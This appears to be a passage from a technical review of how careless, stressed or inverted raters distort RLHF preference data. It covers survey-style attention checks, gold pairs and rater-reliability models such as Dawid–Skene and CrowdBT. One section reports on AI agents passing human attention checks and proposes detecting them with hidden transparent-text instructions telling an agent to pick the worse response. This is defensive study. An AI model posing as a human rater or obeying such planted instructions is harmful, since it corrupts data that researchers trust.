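In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another possible source of bias. They suggest that raters who work under heavy pressure or read distressing material for hours may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They present this as an untested hypothesis.

In their model, if a fraction f of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a comforting response by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of the comforting response by about 3.3. The numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured f or δ.

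Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the bias. It would also add less information than expected if raters who work together tend to shift together. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Testing the reward model on labels from the same workforce would not reveal the bias either, because the test labels would share it.

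The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and it isn't known how often those workers also compare chatbot responses. A stressed rater may also read carefully and choose the response they intend to. That label is not a flip, though it may still be a poor guide to what users need.

The hypothesis is falsifiable. If it is right, raters should prefer comforting responses more strongly as they see more distressing material, and this preference should affect chatbots most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and only weakly on neutral questions. An ordinary preference for friendliness would better explain a chatbot that is equally warm on every topic.

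Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, on 200 prompts. It would test whether their measures of comforting language are reliable, but not whether stress caused any difference. To test the effect of stress, researchers would need rater-level records from a labeling company or an experiment that compares people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions. The experiment would need ethical review because the material could harm participants.

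## Checks from survey research

Test labels can share the raters' biases, so developers also need ways to check the raters. Psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires, because they rarely know what a careful respondent would have answered. *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* (Curran, 2016) reviews techniques for finding careless answers, and *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) also covers ways to prevent them.

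SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from an association of workplace psychologists, warns that many people may be careless for only part of a survey. These people are much harder to detect than those who never read the questions.

### Attention checks

An instructed-response item tells people which answer to give, such as "Choose Neutral for this question". On a comparison screen, a developer can put an instruction such as "For this pair, please choose B" near the end of one response. With two options, someone who clicks at random passes half the time, so passing a single check is weak evidence of attention.

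Using more checks helps, but the pass mark matters. Suppose each rater sees five checks, and careful raters miss one check in 50. Requiring a perfect score lets through 3% of random clickers but fails about 10% of careful raters. Allowing one mistake fails only 0.4% of careful raters but lets through 19% of random clickers.

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced a longer version that looked like an ordinary question about sports, but the instructions above it told people to ignore the question and click on the title. In a paper version, 28.7% of students with little reason to care about the study failed, compared with 17.5% of students interested in psychology and 14.0% of students under supervision. In a computer version, 46% of 213 participants failed.

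Oppenheimer and colleagues tested whether people who failed the check gave worse data. They asked how much people would pay for a cold soda on a beach, changing only whether it came from a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. People who passed offered $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's, the difference expected from earlier research. Those who failed offered $2.43 and $3.05, which was not a significant difference, and their answers varied far more. When both groups were analyzed together, the effect disappeared. However, the two groups' reactions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment is better evidence that the people who failed gave noisy answers than that they ignored the wording.

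A second experiment suggests an alternative to excluding people. Participants took the check at the start, and anyone who failed had to try again. Of 144 participants, 50 failed at first, 35 of them passed on the second attempt, and all had passed by the fifth. These 50 people then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else. Many of them could evidently answer carefully once having to retry the check had made them read.

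Sending raters back to the instructions is therefore sensible when they fail an early check. But participants in the first experiment finished in about three minutes, while a rater may work for hours, so one check at the start is little evidence of how carefully the rater reads the two-hundredth comparison. An attention check also tests only whether someone read an instruction, so a rater who reads every word and then chooses the longer response will pass.

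### Gold pairs

A gold pair is a comparison with a known right answer, which the developer mixes in with the ordinary ones. If a rater gets each gold pair right with probability p, the chance of scoring at least 15 out of 20 is

Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 15 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 20. The table applies this to several raters, using 15 as the pass mark.

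| Rater | Average score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 18 | 98.9% |
| The same, but clicks at random on 20% of pairs | 16.4 | 86% |
| The same, but clicks at random on 50% of pairs | 14 | 42% |
| Clicks at random on every pair | 10 | 2.1% |
| Judges as well as the first rater, but inverts every answer | 2 | Almost zero |

The test separates careful raters from those who always click at random, and it fails only 1.1% of the careful ones. It is much worse at catching raters who are careless some of the time. A rater who guesses on half of all pairs still has a 42% chance of passing.

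A very low score is more informative than an ordinary failure. Someone clicking at random scores 2 or less about once in 5,000 attempts, so a rater who scores that low is almost certainly reading the question or the scale backwards. The developer can ask the rater how they understood the question and, if they had it backwards, reverse their labels rather than discard good judgments.

The total score can hide a partial inversion. A rater who reverses their answers only on questions about harm might get 9 of 10 helpfulness pairs right but only 1 of 10 harm pairs. Their total would be 10 of 20, the same as the average for random clicking. Scoring each type of question separately reveals the difference.

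The choice of gold pairs also determines whether the test detects raters who always pick the longer response. Such a rater will always pass if the longer response is right in 15 of the 20 pairs, and always fail if it is right in only 10.

Gold pairs tend to be easier than real ones, because a pair needs an obvious winner for its right answer to be known. Raters who click at random on 5% of easy pairs and 35% of hard ones, but are otherwise always right, would still average 19.5 out of 20 on easy gold pairs. Harder gold pairs would reveal more of this random clicking, but the right answer may then depend on taste. If a developer marks the shorter answer about cooking eggs as correct, a rater who lives in the mountains and prefers the answer with a note on altitude will fail the check.

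One way around this is to hide a factual error in an otherwise good response, for instance by changing "six minutes" to "sixteen minutes" in the third paragraph of the egg answer. The pair then has a definite winner, but raters have to read closely to find it.

### Asking about the same pair again

In a swapped repeat, a rater sees an earlier pair again with the positions of the two responses switched. Someone who always clicks left will choose a different response the second time, and someone who clicks at random will match their earlier choice half the time. The check doesn't catch a rater who chooses by length or inverts every answer, because their choices are consistent.

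Swapped repeats can wrongly flag careful raters when the two responses are close in quality. If the pass mark is 14 matches out of 20 repeats, random clickers pass 6% of the time, and raters who repeat their own choices 85% of the time fail 2% of the time. But raters who are only 68% consistent, the rate in the three-day test of personalized responses, fail 47% of the time. Many of them may be careful people with weak preferences, so it is better to repeat pairs on which the rater first reported a strong preference.

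*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used both swapped repeats and catch items, in which the two responses were identical. Each of its eight raters saw three repeats, at least 12 items after the originals. Raters gave the same similarity score as before for meaning in 19 of the 24 repeats and for form in 18. They gave the catch items the maximum score of 5 in 46 of 48 judgments and a 4 in the other two.

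Different raters agreed only modestly on meaning, with a score of 0.33 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since each rater was self-consistent and passed the catch items, much of the disagreement probably came from different standards. However, the sample was small, and raters may have passed the catch items without reading carefully, because a glance can be enough to see that two texts are identical.

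When a preference task shows two identical responses, the right answer is a tie. Without a tie button, even a careful rater has to pick one of them, so the choice alone is weak evidence of carelessness.

Survey researchers also use reversed items to check consistency. In Oppenheimer and colleagues' first experiment, answers to positive and reversed items correlated at −0.57 among people who passed the instruction check, but only −0.28 among those who failed. Researchers collecting preference data can do the same by asking "Which response is better?" and later "Which is worse?" about the same pair. A careful rater should choose a different response each time.

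Some raters may miss the change of question, so this check can create the errors it is meant to find. Developers should therefore keep answers to the reversed question out of the training data. Raters who are indifferent can also look careless. Weijters and colleagues expected more contradictory answers on scales without a midpoint, because neutral people have to pick a side each time and may pick inconsistently. A rater who thinks two responses are equally good but has no tie button could do the same.

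### Patterns in the clicks

Other checks need no special questions, and the simplest is response time. Participants who failed Oppenheimer and colleagues' check took an average of 153 seconds to finish the first experiment, and those who passed took 191. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* (2022) removed anyone who answered 63 items in under three minutes, a cutoff of about 2.9 seconds per item.

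A fixed time cutoff doesn't suit preference data, because responses vary in length. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs about two and a half minutes for two 300-word responses, but only a few seconds for two short sentences. Words per minute over a whole session is a better measure, because a single quick click may be legitimate. A careful rater can stop reading once one response gets an important fact wrong. Timing is also a poor way to detect polarity errors, as the mistakes on Google's reversed scale showed.

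The long-string index is the longest run of identical answers. It detects people who choose the same option all the way down a questionnaire, but researchers disagree about the cutoff. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* (2023) cites one recommendation to flag runs of more than seven and another researcher's view that the right cutoff is hard to determine.

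The recommended cutoff would work badly on preference data. If software randomly assigns responses to the left or right, a careful rater's clicks will follow the pattern of coin tosses. Over 100 comparisons, about 31% of careful raters would click the same side more than seven times in a row by chance.

Counting left clicks is more useful. Over 500 comparisons, a careful rater should click left about 250 times, and chance will rarely move the count by more than 22. A rater who clicks left without looking on a fifth of pairs will click left about 300 times in total, which is obvious over 500 comparisons, though the same habit would be hard to see over 100.

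Split-half consistency tests whether a person's answers form a stable pattern. In a questionnaire, researchers divide the items on each topic into odd- and even-numbered ones, score each half, and correlate the two sets of scores for each person. For preference data, a developer could estimate how much a rater values brevity, detail, formatting and so on from their odd-numbered comparisons, then again from their even-numbered ones. The two sets of estimates should be similar for a careful rater and unrelated for one who clicks at random. A rater who chooses by length alone would also pass, because those choices form a stable pattern too.

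Researchers don't always score this index in the same direction. In Ertuna and colleagues' version, high values mean inconsistency, while *Effects of Response Option Order* removed people with values below 0.30. A developer who applied that cutoff to Ertuna and colleagues' version would discard the most consistent raters, which is a polarity error in the check itself.

Outlier scores measure how unusual a person's answers are. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance,

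D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m),

where x is the person's list of answers, m is the average list, and S records how much the answers vary and how they are related. Someone who strongly agrees with both "I feel happy" and "I feel sad" gets a high score because few people combine those answers, even if each answer is common by itself. According to *Using heterogeneous sources of data*, this measure works well only when careless answers are truly random.

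A person-fit score measures how well someone's answers match a model. It is more practical for preference data because most raters see different pairs. One version averages the log probability that the reward model gave to each of the rater's choices. On pairs with a reward gap of 2, the average is about −0.37 for careful raters, −1.13 for random clickers and −1.89 for an inverted rater. The score depends on having a good reward model, and unusual taste also lowers it.

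*Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* (2026) explains that such methods look for atypical answers, on the assumption that most respondents are attentive. If most raters judged responses by their length, a reward model trained on their labels would give its worst person-fit scores to the few who read carefully.

### Using several checks together

The table shows which checks can detect each kind of error, assuming that each rater sees enough checks and that software randomizes each response's side.

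| Check | Random clicking | Always clicking left | Going by length | One polarity error | Inverted rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Yes | Yes | Only if the rater skips the text | No | Usually not |
| Gold pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the shorter response often wins | Only on a gold pair | Yes |
| Identical responses with a tie button | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Swapped repeats | Yes | Yes | No | Only on a repeated pair | No |
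| Reversed question | Yes | Yes | Only if the rater misses the change | Only on a repeated pair | Only if one of the questions is inverted |
| Response times | Often | Often | Often | No | No |
| Count of left clicks | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Split-half consistency | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Person-fit scores | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes |

Isolated polarity errors are the hardest to find, since even repeating a pair doesn't show which of the rater's two answers is wrong. Gold pairs are the most useful single check, mainly because they can expose a rater who has inverted the scale and, if the pairs are chosen well, one who judges responses by length.

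*Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* notes that researchers generally recommend combining several indices, because each detects only one kind of carelessness. But adding checks also adds false alarms. If each of five independent checks flags 5% of careful raters, about 23% of careful raters will fail at least one. Flagging only raters who fail at least two reduces that to about 2%. If each check also detects 60% of random clickers, the two-failure rule still catches about 91% of them. It would miss some raters with a single bad habit, such as always clicking left, so a clear failure on the relevant check should be enough to prompt a closer look.

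Some cutoffs produce false alarms even when everyone in a group answers carefully. *Effects of Response Option Order* removed people whose Mahalanobis distance was above the 95th percentile, a cutoff that would flag 5% of such a group.

### Whose labels disappear

The Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook* warns that removing respondents makes a sample less random and its results harder to generalize. The effect can be large if some groups fail more often. Suppose 20 of 100 raters are reading in a second language, and 25% of them fail a wordy attention check, compared with 5% of the others. Excluding everyone who fails reduces the second-language readers' share from 20% to 16.5%, even if they all judged the responses carefully.

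Oppenheimer and colleagues found no reliable differences by age or gender between people who passed and failed their first check, but their participants all came from one university. Those who failed scored much lower on a scale of how much they enjoy thinking. This could reflect a real difference in personality or careless answers to the scale.

Preventing careless answers avoids some of these losses. The *Student Notebook* cites experiments in which warning people about the consequences of carelessness, or promising feedback on the quality of their answers, affected some forms of careless responding. Developers can also let raters retry an early check, as Oppenheimer and colleagues did. They can then compare the reward model's behavior before and after removing the raters who fail.

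### Whether a chatbot can pass

Checks that test whether a respondent is reading are easy for a language model to pass. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to take surveys and gave it 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each. The agent passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). It also answered reversed items consistently. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent always typed 17.

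Westwood's agent can also imitate human reading times, mouse movements and typing, including typos. To save time, Westwood generated the answers for the main experiments without simulating this behavior. The 99.8% pass rate is therefore strong evidence that attention checks can't keep such agents out, but it isn't evidence about checks on behavior.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that verifies identities and monitors devices over time. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who get help from a chatbot. One of the five authors is an employee of the survey platform Prolific and another is a former adviser to it, but the distinction is still important. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a Prolific pilot in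 which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. This suggests that many people got help, not that agents took the survey.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on detecting AI agents in surveys. The researchers tried 12 tests on AI agents, participants from seven online platforms and 211 people they had met in person. Five tests worked well, and ordinary attention checks were not among them. The best one checked for typing that was unusually fast or regular, had too few keystrokes, or involved pasting in ways people normally don't. Another used tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for a person. Two more hid instructions in transparent text, which an agent can read but a person can't see. The last was reCAPTCHA, a common tool for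 blocking bots.

| Who answered | Flagged by typing alone | Flagged by any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's Atlas agent with human help | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The platform figures may include people who pasted text or looked up answers, so they are not exact counts of agents. Outside experts built six agents without knowing the tests, and all six were always detected. An agent whose designer knew the tests and could practice on the survey was never detected, though the designer did not try to defeat reCAPTCHA.

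The most effective test requires typing, which most comparison tasks don't. Developers could add it by asking raters for a written reason on some pairs. Hidden instructions are easier to adapt. For example, developers could add transparent text to a gold pair telling an agent to choose the worse response. But the screen readers that blind people use may read that text aloud, so a rater who fails deserves a chance to explain. Repeating pairs with the responses swapped is unlikely to help much, because a language model can be about as consistent as a person.

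Zhang and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that the undetected agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. This is less reassuring for preference data, because the agent cost about $17 an hour and some laboratories pay lawyers $400 an hour. An agent that could pass the tests on an expert labeling project might therefore be very profitable.

People still produce much of the bad survey data. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and took surveys for money. Typing tests might not flag such a rater, but gold pairs that require close reading probably would.

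Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that the designers of agents can't prepare for them. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that this conflicts with the scientific practice of publishing methods, since designers can learn what to avoid from every published test. They expect platforms to turn to video, eye tracking and other physical evidence that a person is present. Such monitoring would be harder to fool, but they warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid being identified might refuse to take part.

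## Statistical models of each rater's reliability

Gold pairs only work when the right answer is already known. If several raters label the same ordinary pairs, a developer can also estimate each rater's reliability from how often the raters agree with one another.

Suppose every pair has an answer that all careful raters would give, and raters make their errors independently. Ana gives that answer 90% of the time and Ben 80%. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 74% of pairs. In general, if two raters are right with probabilities a and b,

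2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

One such equation can't separate a from b, but three raters give three equations. Cal reads the scale backwards and is right only 10% of the time, so he agrees with Ana on 18% of pairs and with Ben on 26%. The left-hand side is then 0.48 for Ana and Ben, −0.64 for Ana and Cal, and −0.48 for Ben and Cal. Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the other gives

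(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × (−0.64) / (−0.48) = 0.64.

Ana is therefore right either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the agreement rates alone can't settle which.

### Alternating between answers and raters

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method alternates between inferring the right answers from the raters' estimated accuracy and re-estimating that accuracy from the inferred answers.

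Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label six pairs. Ana makes one mistake, Ben makes another, and Cal inverts every answer.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | A | B | A | A |
| Ben | A | B | A | B | B | B |
| Cal | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Majority | A | B | A | B | B | A |
| Careful answer | A | B | A | B | A | B |

The developer can't see the last row. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) starts from the share of votes for each answer, so here the majority answer to each pair starts with a probability of 2/3. A rater's accuracy is the average probability of the answers they gave. Ana sided with the majority on five pairs and against it on one, so her accuracy is (5 × 2/3 + 1/3)/6 = 61%. Ben's is also 61%, and Cal's is 44%.

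The next step uses these accuracies to update the answers. On pair 5, Ana's vote for A and Ben's vote for B cancel out because the two raters seem equally accurate. Cal chose B, but he seems to be wrong more often than right, so his vote counts slightly in favor of A. The odds for A are now 1.25 to 1, a probability of 56%. Repeating the two steps strengthens the pattern.

| Round | Accuracy of Ana and Ben | Accuracy of Cal | Probability that A is right on pair 5 |
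|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 67% | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 77% | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 82% | 7% | 93% |
| Limit | 83% | 0% | 100% |

The majority vote gets pairs 5 and 6 wrong, while the algorithm gets all six right by reversing Cal's labels. In practice, six pairs are far too few to justify such certainty. The example gives each rater a single accuracy, but the full method allows a separate error rate for each correct answer, so it can describe someone who nearly always clicks left.

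### Adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry model

Dawid and Skene's method infers the answer to each pair separately. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced CrowdBT, which estimates rewards and reliability together. A rater of reliability η prefers the first response with probability

ησ(Δ) + (1 − η)σ(−Δ).

With a reward gap of 2, a rater with η = 1 chooses the better response 88% of the time, as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts. At η = 0.5 the probability is 50% regardless of the gap, so the rater's labels don't affect the rewards. At η = 0 it is 12%, and the model treats each label as if the rater had carefully chosen the other response. This is the random-flip formula with a separate flip rate, 1 − η, for each rater.

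CrowdBT can estimate the reliability of raters who never saw the same pair, because the rewards link different comparisons. If Ana compares A with B, Ben compares B with C, and Cal compares A with C, each rater's label is still evidence about the others' reliability. Chatbot datasets rarely compare a response more than once, so the links have to come from giving the same pair to several raters or from a reward model that pools information across similar responses.

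In a newer variant, *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses σ(βΔ) instead, where β runs from −1 for an inverted rater to 1 for a good one. The two formulas describe different kinds of error. A rater with β = 0.5 picks the better response 62% of the time when the gap Δ is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 4. This describes someone with poor judgment who still recognizes a clear winner. A CrowdBT rater with η = 0.75 never picks the better response more than 75% of the time, however large the gap, which better describes someone who clicks at random on half of all pairs.

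Both methods help little when most raters are good. Chen and colleagues had 624 people judge which of two passages was harder to read, and CrowdBT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 79.2%. Gold checks had already removed the worst raters from that dataset. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters, the ordinary model deteriorated sharply, while the methods that estimate reliability deteriorated much less.

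### What an inverted rater is worth

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a label reveals. It treats the rater as a noisy channel that carries the careful answer to the file and reverses it with probability ε. The capacity of this channel, in bits per label, is

1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

H(ε) and H(1 − ε) are equal, so a rater who is always wrong carries as much information as one who is always right.

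| Flip rate | Information per label | Weight of the rater's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | Unlimited |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 2.2 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | −2.2 |
| 100% | 1 bit | Unlimited, but negative |

The last column is log((1 − ε)/ε), the best weight for a rater's vote when errors are independent and the developer knows ε. With these weights, one rater with a 10% flip rate outweighs five with 40% flip rates who all choose the other response. An inverted rater's vote gets a negative weight, so it counts as a vote for the other response. Until the developer knows that the rater is inverted, the rater's labels do more damage than random clicks.

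Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, use the same idea to weight raters. They multiply 1 − H by the difference between the rater's share of right answers and share of wrong answers on items that experts have labeled. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 0.42, and one who is right 10% of the time gets about −0.42.

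Raykar and Yu score raters by (α + β − 1)². In a comparison task, α could be how often the rater chooses left when the left response is better, and β how often they choose right when the right one is better. A rater who is always correct scores 1, and so does one who inverts every answer. A rater who clicks at random scores 0, and so does one who always clicks left, since α is then 1 and β is 0. Simple accuracy can miss a rater who always clicks left if the better response is usually on the left. Raykar and Yu's algorithm doesn't need gold pairs. It repeatedly removes the raters it identifies as spammers and infers the answers again from the rest.

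For a rater who is right with probability p whichever answer is correct, the score becomes (2p − 1)². Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, call the average of this score over all raters the collective quality of the crowd, q, and prove that the number of labels needed per item is proportional to 1/q. Suppose 70% of raters are careful, 20% click at random and 10% are inverted, so 20% of the labels are flipped. To find the winner of a close pair, a developer who weights everyone equally needs 2.8 times as many labels as with careful raters alone. A developer who knows each rater's type needs only 1.25 times as many, because q is 0.8.

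### Which way is up

More labels can't resolve the choice between 90% and 10% for Ana's accuracy. Take any set of rewards and reliabilities that fits the data, then replace every reward by its negative and every η by 1 − η. The gap Δ becomes −Δ, so the probability of a label for the first response becomes

(1 − η)σ(−Δ) + ησ(Δ),

which is what it was before. This holds for every label, so the likelihood of the whole dataset is unchanged. One solution describes mostly careful raters, and the other describes mostly inverted raters with all the rewards upside down.

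Choosing between solutions that fit the labels equally well requires something outside the labels. Chen and colleagues usually start fitting with η = 1 for every rater, which assumes that most raters are right. They also tried starting from each rater's score on five gold pairs. In simulations with 100 raters, they measured how many pairs of items each method ranked correctly.

| Raters' average accuracy | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | CrowdBT, starting from η = 1 | CrowdBT, starting from gold pairs |
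|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 17% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When most raters were wrong, CrowdBT without gold pairs reversed the ranking, and at 33% it did worse than the ordinary model. The 84.9% in the second row is probably partly due to luck. With an average accuracy of 50%, this sample happened to lean slightly toward the right answers and CrowdBT amplified that lean, but another sample could have leaned the other way.

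Karger and colleagues justify the assumption that raters are right on average by suggesting that the truth can be defined as whatever most of the crowd agrees on. That may be reasonable for sorting photographs, but it is risky when the question is confusing. If 60% of raters misread "less harmful" as "more harmful", the algorithm will reverse the labels of the 40% who read it correctly. If software has reversed every label in the file, the algorithm will still score the raters as highly reliable.

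If overlapping comparisons connect all the raters, the only missing fact is whether the ranking for the whole dataset is reversed. A developer can fit the model first and then check it on ten gold pairs. A ranking that is right on most pairs will pass, while the reversed ranking will fail badly. As with individual raters, questions about harm and helpfulness need separate checks.

### When raters share a shortcut

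Dawid and Skene's model assumes that different raters' labels are independent given the right answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption. Raters who share a habit violate it, and even a minority of such raters can do harm.

Suppose five raters label every pair. Three are careful and give the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. The other two always choose the longer response, which is better in 60% of pairs. A majority vote is right 80% of the time. The algorithm starts from the same votes, but after one round it estimates the accuracy of the two length raters at 74% and that of the careful raters at 70%, because the length raters always agree with each other. It then gives the length raters' votes more weight, which raises their estimated accuracy further. With enough pairs, the estimates reach 100% for the length raters and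 56% for the careful ones. The algorithm then always infers that the longer response is better, which is right only 60% of the time.

Raters who consult the same chatbot would have a similar effect, and so would the shared stress that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes.

If the developer suspects a particular shortcut, the model can include it. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier method, FactorBT, in which each label comes either from the reward gap or from irrelevant features such as position on the screen. Length could be one such feature, but the developer would still have to decide how much of the raters' preference for long answers is irrelevant, since some raters may have good reasons for it.

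### Unreliable, or just different

A single reliability score can also discount raters who hold a minority preference. Suppose half of the pairs differ in factual accuracy, and all raters agree on those. The other half differ in length, and 70% of raters prefer brevity while 30% prefer detail. If the algorithm treats the majority's preference as correct, raters who prefer detail match its answers on exactly half of the pairs. They get the same score as raters who click at random, so they lose their influence on the factual pairs too.

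Estimating reliability separately for each kind of pair makes this worse in one respect, because the minority then scores 100% on facts but 0% on taste. The algorithm treats their taste votes as inverted and counts their votes for detail as votes for brevity. No label model can distinguish a real difference in taste from a misread scale without further evidence. A developer who wants to keep real disagreement should ask these raters about their choices before reversing their votes.

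*A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) points out that it is unrealistic to assume that each rater has a fixed accuracy when some questions are harder than others. Under that assumption, a rater who mostly receives close pairs will look less reliable than an equally careful one who receives easy pairs.

### Results on chatbot data

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on chatbot data. They applied Dawid and Skene's method to the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, allowing a tie as a third answer. They dropped pairs whose inferred answer was a tie, gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed, and trained chatbots with DPO.

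Llama-3-8B's win rate against a fixed GPT-4 model rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose by about one point on AlpacaEval 2, which was not statistically significant, and fell by about one point on Arena-Hard.

The gains may not have come from knowing which raters were reliable. The method raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so it also removed about 1,750 contested pairs from training. Huang and colleagues show that dropping pairs on which raters reported low confidence helped less, but they did not try dropping the same number of pairs using vote counts alone to choose them.

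Their results on HelpSteer2 add to the doubt. That dataset has no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the record as a rater, which gave them six. Zhang and colleagues, who studied disagreement in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, report that about 1,000 people labeled HelpSteer2, so each position probably mixes labels from many of them. Yet Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 3.0 points, slightly more than with MultiPref's real identifiers. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the positions capture useful differences, but a benefit from removing contested pairs would explain the gain at least as well.

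*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 raters from PRISM, the dataset in which people scored responses with a slider. Each line converts a reward model's output into a prediction of that person's scores. This reduced the average prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. Much of the improvement came from learning how high or low each person tends to score, which doesn't change the order of the responses.

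The slopes are more relevant to polarity errors, because an inverted rater should have a negative slope. Only one of the 1,394 raters had one, and it was just slightly below zero. Raj's method pulls each slope toward the average, which could hide some inverted raters, but the result suggests that they were rare. This may not be true of pairwise scales, because these raters used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which is hard to misread.

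### Identifiers, overlap and enough labels

Pulling estimates toward the average is useful when raters have few labels. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labeled very few pairs. Raj's method gives a rater's own estimate the weight

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is how much raters really vary and V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. If accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 80%, the weight is about 27% for someone with six labels and 93% for someone with 225.

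*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about privacy, limited each rater to six samples to make the raters more diverse. The limit also makes individual reliability almost impossible to estimate, because someone who gets five of six right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Few public datasets have everything these models need.

| Dataset | Rater identifiers | Overlap | Labels per rater |
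|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No | One label per pair | Unknown |
| HelpSteer2 | No | Three to five raters per pair | About 75 |
| MultiPref | Yes | Four raters per pair | About 225 |
| PRISM | Yes | Very little, because people rated their own conversations | Varies |
| PluriHarms | Yes | All 100 raters scored the same prompts | 150 |

PluriHarms contains harm scores for single prompts rather than comparisons, so MultiPref is the only dataset in the table with rater identifiers, overlap between raters and direct comparisons. The figure of 225 labels per rater comes from Zhang and colleagues, who report 189 raters. Huang and colleagues report 227 raters, which would make the figure about 184.

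Cleaning the data before release can also remove evidence of disagreement between raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five labels per pair but kept only the three that agreed most. With five raters and two possible answers, at least three always agree, so this rule would make even random clickers look unanimous. The dataset's graded scale reduces this effect, but its published labels still understate how much raters disagreed.

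A developer can avoid these problems with little extra work by recording a random code for each rater, rather than a name, and collecting several labels for only some of the pairs. If 100 raters each label 500 pairs and a tenth of each rater's pairs are shared with other raters, every rater has 50 labels to compare. That is enough to detect a rater whose labels are inverted, but not to distinguish a rater who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 85% of the time.

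## Training methods that allow for flipped labels

Few public datasets identify their raters, so developers often can't estimate each rater's reliability and have to handle flipped labels during training. They usually do this by changing the loss, and every such change depends on an assumption about which labels are wrong.

### A fixed chance of a random answer

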